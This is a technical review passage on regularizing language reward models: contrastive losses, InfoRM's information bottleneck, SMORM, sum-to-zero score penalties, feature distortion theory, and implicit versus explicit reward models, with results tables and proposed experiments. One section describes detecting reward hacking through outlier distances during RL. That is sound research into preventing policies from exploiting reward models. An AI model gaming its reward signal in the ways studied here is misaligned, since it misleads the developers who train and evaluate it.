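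Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, added a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of hidden states together and pushes others apart. For each preference pair, training picks a random position i in the chosen response and a later position j, whose hidden states should be similar. It also picks a position m in the chosen response and a position n in the rejected one, whose hidden states should differ. The measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. With h for hidden states in the chosen response and h′ for those in the rejected response, the loss is

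$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \sigma(\cos(h_i, h_j)) - \log\left(1 - \sigma(\cos(h_m, h'_n))\right)$$

and training minimizes L_reward + λL_contrast. (The published formula lacks the minus signs, presumably by mistake, since minimizing it as printed would push the hidden states the wrong way.)

The idea comes from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how likely an action is to lead to a goal. Here the goal is a later point in a response that people preferred, and the loss trains earlier hidden states to reflect whether the text is likely to reach that point.

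Unlike a language-modeling loss, the contrastive loss uses the preference labels and does nothing to preserve what the network learned in pretraining. Both losses train hidden states throughout the response, while the Bradley–Terry loss is applied only at the end. The contrastive loss can also act directly on the last hidden state, which is the input to the reward head, when j or n is the final position.

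Most of the experiments are in mathematics. Nath and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model that solves problems by writing Python, and trained reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. With the contrastive loss, AUROC was higher than an ordinary reward model's by about 0.05 on test problems from GSM8K and 0.09 on those from MATH, the two sources of training data. The average gain on five other sets of math problems was 0.04. So the contrastive loss helped less on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found for GRM.

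The gains carried over to PPO. These are the percentages of problems that the policy solved, averaged over four runs, with the starting model's published scores for reference:

| Test set | Starting model | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
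| ASDiv | 77.7 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The policy ended up below its starting point on four of the seven sets with the ordinary reward model and on none with the contrastive one. As with Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers, this comparison does not need a gold reward model as a proxy for the truth.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. Llama 3 8B reward models trained on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data reached 70.5% accuracy on held-out pairs with the contrastive loss and 68.2% without it.

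Nath and colleagues also used the hidden states directly to filter solutions. They averaged the final hidden states of all the chosen training responses and compared each new solution with that average as it was being generated. Discarding solutions whose similarity fell below zero and taking a majority vote among the rest raised accuracy on MATH from 55.6% to 59.6%. Stopping each solution when its similarity fell below zero would have saved more than half of the tokens. However, an unfinished response can score highly because it looks promising, which is a problem if the reward is supposed to reflect a complete answer.

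### Squeezing out what preference doesn't need

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, start from the opposite intuition to GRM's. They argue that reward models fail because their hidden states carry too much, including features like length that happen to go with the labels. Their remedy is an information bottleneck. If X is the input text, S an internal representation and Y the preference label, the aim is to maximize

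$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a representation that predicts the label. The second penalizes anything else that it reveals about the text.

Neither term can be computed exactly, so InfoRM approximates them. An extra layer turns the last hidden state into a mean m_k and a standard deviation s_k for each dimension k of a new vector. The model then draws that vector at random from the corresponding normal distributions, and a small network turns the result into a score. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus β times the following cost, added up over the two responses:

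$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(m_k^2 + s_k^2 - 1 - \log s_k^2\right)$$

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise, so it carries no information about the response and adds no KL penalty. If the network uses that dimension to encode something definite, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence rises to 2.3 nats. This lowers the total loss only when the information reduces the reward loss by more than β times the KL divergence.

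This gives a clear reason to expect less memorization, since remembering which response won a particular pair takes a lot of information and helps only with that pair.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to length. When the longer response is usually the preferred one, length still predicts the label and takes little information to encode. A bottleneck therefore has no basis for discarding it, even though people didn't really care about length.

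Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a 7B-parameter gold reward model and proxies of up to 1.4B, a wider gap than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Under PPO, the ordinary 1.4B proxy's gold score eventually fell while its own score kept rising. InfoRM's gold score kept rising, even after the researchers mislabeled 25% of the training pairs. They also tried KL penalties of different strengths with the ordinary reward model. A small penalty improved results until it grew too large, but InfoRM did better than the ordinary model at every strength.

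They then trained 7B reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. They tuned the learning rate and KL penalty for each method. The table gives the share of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won, excluding ties. WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

| Prompts | Ordinary | Ordinary with KL penalty | Ensemble | WARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 82% | 72% | 64% | 62% |
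| Harmlessness | 80% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| AlpacaFarm | 66% | 59% | 60% | 51% |
| Reddit summaries | 86% | 88% | 85% | 78% |

AlpacaFarm is the only row with prompts from outside the training data, and InfoRM's lead is smallest there. Against WARM it disappears.

The 2025 successor keeps the same loss for the reward model and adds a penalty during reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues noticed that responses which GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking lie far from ordinary responses in InfoRM's compressed space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance

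$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

where s is a response's compressed vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the starting model's responses. It is a distance in units of the normal spread in each direction, so a small step in a direction that hardly ever varies counts as a large one. The policy's reward becomes the score minus γD(s). The same distance gives a warning signal, the proportion of responses that a statistical test marks as outliers, which a developer can watch during training. Miao and colleagues didn't see these outliers in ordinary reward models.

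The larger set of experiments also shows a weakness. These are InfoRM's wins and losses, without the new penalty, against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty:

| Base model | Helpfulness, win / loss (%) | Harmlessness, win / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 |

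InfoRM wins easily on helpfulness. It is roughly level on harmlessness, losing slightly with two of the four models. Adding the distance penalty turned the Qwen result into a narrow win, 33.9% to 27.1%. So for harmful requests, keeping the policy near its starting point seems to matter about as much as a better reward model.

### Learning attribute ratings alongside preferences

SMORM, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose as an alternative to GRM, keeps the two-headed design but replaces the language head with one that predicts ratings. Some datasets rate each response on attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. SMORM minimizes

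$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{reward}} + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W h - a \rVert^2\right]$$

where a is the list of ratings, h the last hidden state and W the weights of the attribute head. The second term is an ordinary squared error, and the rated responses needn't be the ones in the preference pairs. After training, a developer can use the reward head alone, the average of the predicted attributes, or both.

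This loss acts on the same vector that the reward head takes as input, and it trains the network to encode features that people use to judge responses. Having to predict correctness and verbosity separately makes it harder for the network to give an answer a high reward just because it is long.

These are the RewardBench results for 2B models with linear heads, with the ordinary model and GRM repeated for comparison:

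| Training pairs | Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400K | Ordinary | 95.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| 400K | GRM, SFT regularizer | 96.1 | 40.1 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
| 400K | SMORM, reward head | 96.1 | 45.5 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| 40K | Ordinary | 94.7 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| 40K | GRM, SFT regularizer | 94.7 | 40.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
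| 40K | SMORM, reward head | 96.1 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 71.0 |

SMORM scores 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than GRM, a difference small enough that chance could produce it. GRM trained only on the preference pairs, while SMORM also trained on 240,000 responses rated by GPT models in the larger setting and 20,000 rated by people in the smaller one.

In the 40K rows, SMORM gained 15 points on Safety and only 4 on Reasoning, while GRM gained 19 on Reasoning and nothing on Safety. This pattern would be expected if the network learns about conduct from ratings and text prediction protects its knowledge of math and code. But both group scores are noisy, and the pattern is absent with 400,000 pairs.

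Joint training helped the attribute head more than the reward head. For the 7B model with 40,000 pairs, it raised the attribute head's score from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. Ratings are scarce and preference pairs are common, so it makes sense that the head trained on ratings gains more from sharing a network.

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems in support, but neither is strong evidence. The first is that a response's average predicted attribute score r_m is at least cr − ε, where r is the reward head's score and c and ε are constants. Because the theorem assumes that the hidden states are bounded, both scores are bounded, and the inequality holds for almost any two heads if ε is large enough. The theorem also guarantees only that the response with the higher reward has a higher minimum attribute score, not that its actual score is higher. The second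 theorem is that, given enough data, joint training gives lower error than training either head alone. It assumes that one set of features is right for both tasks. If the same assumption held for text prediction, similar reasoning would seem to favor GRM, whose two objectives Zhang and colleagues consider in conflict.

### Constraining the scores instead

A simpler approach leaves the hidden states alone and restrains the numbers that come out. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that this regularizes the hidden states anyway. A linear reward head's score is

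$$r = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\psi$$

where ψ is the angle between w and h. In their experiments the length of w barely moved from its initial value of about 1, so the Bradley–Terry loss can only widen the gap between two scores by changing the hidden states. They found that the distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states grew throughout training, and grew very unevenly. They blame this for overoptimization, by which they mean that accuracy improves on familiar data and stalls or falls elsewhere.

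Their fix, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds λ times the squared average score in a batch of B pairs:

$$L_{\text{BSR}} = \left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(r_{i,\text{chosen}} + r_{i,\text{rejected}}\right)\right)^2$$

Hong and colleagues say that this pulls on each score in proportion to its own size, and so restrains outliers. That would be true of a penalty on the squares of the individual scores. The formula they print pulls equally on every score in the batch, and scores of 30 and −30 cost no more than scores of 3 and −3. Averaged over random batches, it comes to

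$$\bar r^{\,2} + \frac{\text{Var}(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})}{4B}$$

where r̄ is the overall mean score. What it discourages is therefore a drifting average and, more weakly, prompts for which both responses score high or both score low. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores such shifts completely, so there is something here to regularize, but it isn't quite what the paper describes.

The penalty seems to change what the reward model relies on. Hong and colleagues trained 8B models on Skywork's preference data and tested them on RM-Bench, where the Hard pairs match a concise good response with a detailed bad one. The first row is Skywork's released model.

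| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Accuracy rises by 8 points on Hard pairs and falls by 6.5 on Easy pairs, and the average doesn't change. The model now favors detailed answers less, which is the effect that text prediction should have under the trivial-features hypothesis. The smallest λ gives nearly the same results as Skywork's model, so differences in the training recipe probably don't explain the trend.

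Policies trained against the two reward models differ in the same way. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with λ = 0.001 gave responses about 40% shorter than the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its length-controlled win rate was 9.02%, compared with 8.41%, which is the 7% relative gain reported in the abstract.

Other constraints on the scores have had mixed success. *reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy when the researchers altered the wording of Chat-Hard pairs. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) corrects for how the distance between two hidden states affects the size of each update. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a penalty much like BSR on reward models that also read images, but left it out of the final recipe. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proves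 that its penalty keeps score gaps finite and calls this a guarantee against overoptimization. It is a guarantee only in a narrow sense, since a reward model with modest gaps can still rank a bad response first.

### Discarding or retaining?

InfoRM and GRM seem to contradict each other. InfoRM's bottleneck penalizes all information about the text and keeps only what predicts the label, while GRM's language-modeling loss penalizes discarding information that predicts the next word, most of which is unrelated to preference.

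But the two losses act in different places. InfoRM's penalty applies to the compressed vector between the last hidden state and the score, so it does not limit how much information the hidden states hold. GRM's loss applies to the hidden states and does not limit how the reward head uses them. A network trained with both could keep a broad set of features in its hidden states, while a feature would affect the score only if it improved preference prediction enough to offset InfoRM's penalty.

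The two methods also protect against different failures. Suppose every training pair is about cooking, and the reward model later has to judge code. Nothing in training leads the bottleneck to pass on information about whether a program runs. A language-modeling loss may keep that information in the hidden states, but the reward head still hasn't learned a weight for it. Keeping the information helps only if the network represents "this recipe works" and "this program works" similarly, so that a weight learned on one carries over to the other. GRM relies on this similarity, which is plausible for a pretrained language model. The bottleneck method assumes that most errors on new data come from the reward head using irrelevant information.

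Hong and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. For the ordinary reward model, it was 23.3 on training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With BSR, it was 33.5 and 33.6. Ordinary training had apparently confined the training responses to fewer directions, an effect that didn't carry over to new responses. This seems to favor retention, although the figures come from one pair of models, and effective rank doesn't show which features were lost.

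The experiments with noisy labels don't separate the two ideas, since both GRM and InfoRM held up in them.

The published comparisons don't settle this question either. Neither InfoRM paper includes GRM in its main experiments, and Hong and colleagues mention it only as related work. InfoRM combines well with other methods. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with WARM won 47.6% of comparisons against WARM alone and lost 17.2%. No similar comparison exists for a bottleneck combined with a language-modeling loss. The obvious experiment would train four reward models on the same pairs: one with neither loss, one with only the bottleneck loss, one with only the language-modeling loss, and one with both.

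A fifth model that retains pretrained features without predicting any text would be worth adding. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which trains one network both to write and to score responses, describes a way to do this by pulling the weights toward their pretrained values. Ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero, which can itself make a pretrained model forget. If the paper's method worked as well as GRM's loss, the benefit would come from staying close to the pretrained network, and predicting text would be just one way of doing so.

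## Is preserved generative ability the reason for the gains?

Preserved generative ability may be part of the reason, but no published experiment seems to test this directly. Yang and colleagues designed GRM to protect a network's pretrained features, and their results with small datasets suggest those features are worth protecting. But they measured how well reward models judge responses, not how well the networks can still predict text, and several other explanations fit the same results.

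### How a random head distorts features

GRM's rationale comes from research on image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Fine-tuning trains the whole network together with a new head, while linear probing freezes the network and trains only the head. Fine-tuning usually does better on data like the training data, but it can do worse on unfamiliar data. To explain the worse results, Kumar and colleagues studied a network simple enough to analyze.

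That network has two linear layers. The first turns an input x into features Bx, and the head v combines the features into a prediction. For one training example with correct answer y and a squared error, the gradient for the first layer is

$$\nabla_B L = -2\,(y - v^\top B x)\, v\, x^\top$$

Each update to B ends in the factor x^⊤, so it changes B only in the direction of the training input x. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then x^⊤u is 0 and the features Bu never change. But the head applies to all inputs, and during training it adjusts to the features that did change.

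Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the correct answer is always their sum. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with both weights equal to 1, so the correct head multiplies it by 1. But x₂ is 0 in all the training data. The weight b₂ then gets no gradient, and training stops once v times b₁ equals 1. With very small steps, training also keeps b₁² − v² constant, which determines where it stops:

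| Head v at the start | Final v | Final b₁ | Final b₂ | Prediction for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but only the last one is right about x₂. Stopping early wouldn't help the other two, because v moves from 0 to 0.79 or from 2 to 1.82 without passing through 1.

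Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for these linear networks. At every point in training, the error on unfamiliar data satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ge c\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \varepsilon\right)$$

Here φ measures how far the initial head is from the correct one, ε is the error in the pretrained features, k is the number of features, and w⋆ is the correct mapping from inputs to answers. The angle θ describes how the pretrained features line up with the directions missing from the training data, and c depends on how much the unfamiliar data vary. A random head makes φ large. If the pretrained features are also poor, ε is large and the bound drops below zero, which makes it uninformative.

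The remedy is to make φ small by training the head on the frozen network before training both together. Kumar and colleagues prove that this gives no error on unfamiliar data when the features are perfect. In the example above, this corresponds to starting with v = 1.

A language-modeling loss could instead protect the features through a second head that also uses them. Suppose this head is fixed from pretraining, and training adds a penalty μ(b₁ − 1)² for changing the feature. Then only v = 1 and b₁ = 1 minimize both losses, so even a small μ leads to the right answer if training runs long enough. The penalty needs only the training data, since those are the inputs whose features would otherwise change. GRM's protection is weaker because its language head can change along with the features and training stops after one or two passes.

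### Does the theory hold for real networks?

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory with six image datasets for training and ten for unfamiliar test data. In one test, the networks learned to classify sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they learned from satellite images of North America and then had to classify images of Africa and Europe. These are the average accuracies:

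| Method | Familiar data (%) | Unfamiliar data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. Fine-tuning did better on the other two, which were designed to closely resemble the training data. It also did better with a weaker pretrained network, reaching 71% accuracy on unfamiliar animal images compared with 66% for probing. So fine-tuning does worse than probing when the pretrained features are good and the new data are very different from the training data.

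Overfitting doesn't explain these results well. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

Their measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The theory predicts a smaller change for unfamiliar images, but the difference is only 11%. Training the head before fine-tuning reduced both distances by about 94%.

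*Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports a similar check on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Training the head first again reduced distortion, but at least for CLIP, this wasn't enough to give higher accuracy on unfamiliar data than other methods. The features moved about as much for familiar images as for unfamiliar ones.

The remedy may also work for a reason other than preserving features. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) applied it to BERT, an early language model, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Separate training runs reached more similar solutions than under ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers suggest that part of the advantage comes from avoiding certain bad solutions.

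GRM's approach of using the pretraining loss itself has some support. According to *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024), a method called FLYP preserves features better by fine-tuning a network with its pretraining objective. But FLYP uses that objective to train the network for its new task, while GRM adds it with a small weight to a different loss.

### Has anyone trained the reward head first?

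If feature distortion is the problem, training the reward head first should fix much of it without any language-modeling loss. Kumar and colleagues found in one set of experiments that this worked better than explicit regularization. It would also take little compute to try, since a developer can compute the frozen network's hidden states once and reuse them. No one appears to have published a test of it on a language reward model.

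The closest example is a recommendation system. *Progressive Alignment of Recommender Foundation Model through Multi-Phase Post-Training* (2026) describes a model with several heads, one of which predicts rewards. The pretrained network is frozen at first, then trained with a learning rate about a tenth of that used for the newer parts. This is very close to what Kumar and colleagues recommend, but the lower learning rate also limits changes to the features, and recommending items is quite different from judging text.

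Huang and colleagues use the opposite order. They retrain only the reward head during reinforcement learning, after any distortion from the random head has already happened. They keep the language model frozen at this stage mainly to save computation, although they also cite evidence that retraining only the last layer can make a network more robust.

### Comparing frozen and fine-tuned reward models

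Yang and colleagues looked for feature distortion by comparing an ordinary reward model with one whose network stayed frozen. The effect was easiest to see with only 8,000 preference pairs. These are the accuracies, in percent, apparently all for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma:

| Reward model (8K pairs) | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
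| Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |

With 8,000 pairs, the ordinary reward model beat the frozen one on familiar data but lost to it on HHH-Alignment, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. This evidence is weak, because the 3.7-point gap on HHH-Alignment is only about 8 pairs and the two models were practically level on MT-Bench. The frozen model may also have benefited from its nonlinear reward head, since the ordinary model had a linear one.

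More training data barely helped the frozen network. Its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 62.2% with 8,000 training pairs to 63.8% with 400,000, and its accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell slightly. The ordinary reward model kept improving with more data and ended up 7 points ahead on HHH-Alignment. Pretrained features alone are therefore not enough for judging responses, though they may still be worth protecting.

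This also means that reward models don't fit the theory's assumptions very well. In the image experiments, linear probing came within about 2 points of fine-tuning on familiar data, so the pretrained features were nearly good enough for the task. With 400,000 pairs, the frozen reward model trailed by more than 8 points. One possible cause is that pretraining shapes the last hidden state to predict the next token, not to represent the quality of the preceding text. Under Kumar and colleagues' account, fine-tuning can do better even on unfamiliar data when the features need this much adjustment.

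GRM's lead over the ordinary model on HHH-Alignment was 6.8 points with 8,000 pairs, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000. The lead stayed about the same while the frozen network went from scoring above the ordinary model to scoring far below it. Fine-tuning probably damages some useful features and creates others, and a comparison with a frozen network shows only the net effect. GRM may prevent some of the damage while still letting the network learn new features. These results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show which features GRM preserved or whether text prediction depends on them.

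LoRA further complicates the comparison. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that lightweight methods like LoRA do better on unfamiliar data than training every weight, so distortion might be worse with full training.

### Could something else explain the gains?

Adapting the network to the kind of text found in preference data probably explains some of GRM's advantage with small datasets, but not most of it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, text from web pages and books gave at least half of the gain. In Anthropic's four-way test of preference model pretraining, more exposure to the comparison text did not help on its own.

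The gains may also come from giving the network a training signal at every token instead of only at the end of each response. GRM's DPO loss provides this signal too, and with 400,000 pairs it helped about as much as the SFT loss. But with 40,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment by only 1.3 points, so a signal at every token can't be the whole explanation.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the added loss generally reduces overfitting. If so, it should also help on familiar data, and it should help less as the dataset grows. GRM's gains on held-out pairs fit this prediction, falling from 2.9 to 2.7 to 1.1 points across the three dataset sizes, but its gains on HHH-Alignment hardly shrink. Reduced overfitting could explain the gains on familiar data, and better features could explain some of the rest.

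The ordinary models already had some protection from overfitting, since they used LoRA with 5% dropout. Yang and colleagues don't report results with stronger dropout. They did test their simplified version of the adversarial objective, which they call positive regularization. It adds a loss of −log σ(r) on the score r of each chosen response and uses no language head.

The table shows each method's change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary reward model. In the RewardBench column, GRM has a linear head.

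| Training pairs | Method | Held-out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400K | Positive regularization | −0.4 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| 400K | GRM | +1.1 | +6.4 | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| 40K | Positive regularization | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| 40K | GRM | +2.7 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +5.0 |

So not every extra loss on the chosen responses would produce GRM's gains. But positive regularization is a poor test of the overfitting explanation, because a reward model can minimize this loss by raising every score, after which the loss has almost no effect. The size of its gradient with respect to a chosen response's score r is 1 − σ(r), which falls from 0.5 at a score of 0 to 0.02 at a score of 4.

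The result also does not favor feature distortion over the other explanations. The extra loss reaches the network through the same randomly initialized reward head, so it should distort the hidden states rather than protect them.

The ensemble, which also reduces overfitting, gave about half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs, but less than a quarter of it with 40,000. Information bottlenecks also improve reward models, but by discarding information instead of preserving it. No published experiment seems to compare GRM with a range of well-tuned conventional regularizers on the same data.

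### Can the network still predict text?

The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity, which is e raised to the average language-modeling loss per token, so lower is better. No study appears to have measured the perplexity of reward models after training and related it to their accuracy on unfamiliar data, although this is the most direct test of GRM's explanation.

An experiment with ordinary language models shows why nobody should take the answer for granted. *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Wikipedia text before and after training on language-understanding tasks:

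| Training | Perplexity | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.939 | 1.937 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.384 | 1.999 |
| PPO | 6.966 | 1.941 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting general text, even though it trains with a language-modeling loss. The decline was small, about 0.06 nats per token, but PPO caused a much smaller one. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning pulled the model toward the narrow text of its training tasks, while PPO's limits on each update and its KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. GRM's SFT loss could similarly improve predictions of chatbot responses while worsening predictions of other text.

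To measure perplexity in an ordinary reward model, a researcher could put the original language head back, but training a new one on each frozen network would be fairer, since it would test what the hidden states contain. The original head might predict badly even if the hidden states still contained the information, because they could have changed in ways it wasn't trained for.

GRM was less accurate on unfamiliar data when the regularization weight α was 0.1, which suggests that more text prediction isn't always better. A larger weight presumably makes the network better at predicting the chosen responses, so beyond some point better text prediction must come with worse judgments. But accuracy might have fallen only because the reward loss had too little influence. Perplexity measurements would help to separate the two effects.

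### When a language model is its own reward model

A reward model doesn't need a separate head. DPO in effect trains a language model to be its own reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and one with a reward head an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no randomly initialized head and can still write responses. If those two properties were enough to make a reward model generalize well, implicit reward models should do at least as well as explicit ones.

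*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left this question open. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested it by training implicit and explicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equal on familiar data, where the explicit model won 52% of comparisons. On preference data from other sources, the explicit model won more than 90%. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by up to 7%.

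The difference also appeared when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses. They also used each kind of reward model to choose preferred responses for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the way each model computes its score. In their analysis, the hidden states stay fixed and only the output layer learns. Suppose an implicit reward model learns that "Yes" is a better answer than "No". The loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities, which is just the difference between their logits:

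$$\log \pi(\text{Yes}) - \log \pi(\text{No}) = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

Training therefore changes only the language head's weights for those two tokens. The weights for "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same, so the model still gives these answers equal rewards.

An explicit reward model can do better. After one training step on a pair, its score for a new response changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\ h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

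where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. If the hidden state for "Sure" is more like the one for "Yes" than the one for "No", the score for "Sure" goes up.

With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do even worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over ones that disagree, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models got all of them right, but the implicit ones got only about 2%, because raising the probability of one way of agreeing had lowered the probability of others.

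They also trained both kinds of reward model on real preference data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
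| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but much better when they trained on chat and then judged math and code. Razin and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this. GRM's largest gains on RewardBench were also in math and code. Perhaps training through the language head makes better use of what the network learned about those subjects in pretraining. But the advantage nearly disappeared when the models trained on math and then judged chat and code.

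Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to judge proposed Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit reward model judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit one, but generated no correct routes.

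A reward model can judge answers that it has almost no ability to write. For an implicit reward model to score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the original model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer, an increase of that size would raise it to only about one in 45 million.

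That doesn't refute the argument for GRM, which concerns the ability to model text in general rather than to solve a particular problem. GRM also doesn't use its language head to compute the score. Razin and colleagues' theory is about how a model turns fixed hidden states into a score, while Yang and colleagues' claim is about what the hidden states contain. The two fit together well, and protecting the hidden states could be useful because an explicit reward model can recognize a paraphrase only if its hidden states represent both wordings similarly.

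The results show, however, that keeping a language head and avoiding a randomly initialized one aren't enough to make a reward model generalize well. Results from implicit reward models also can't establish the effect of fully preserving text prediction, since DPO can itself make good responses less probable.

Using the language head for scoring isn't necessarily a problem either. Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for models that, like GenRM, use the language head's probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. These models score the response as a whole instead of adding up the probabilities of its words.

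### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher could train several reward models from the same base model on the same preference pairs, with a few random seeds for each. Besides an ordinary reward model and GRM, the experiment would need four variants of ordinary training:

| Change to ordinary training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the reward head first, then the whole network | Feature distortion |
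| Add a language-modeling loss on responses written by the base model | Preserved ability to generate text |
| Add a language-modeling loss on chosen responses with their tokens shuffled | Extra signal from every token |
| Use stronger dropout, tuned on held-out pairs | Less overfitting |

If one of these variants matched GRM on unfamiliar data, the explanation beside it would become much more likely. If GRM still beat the variant trained on the base model's responses, its advantage would probably come from adapting to better or more relevant text. These comparisons would need a test set much larger than HHH-Alignment.

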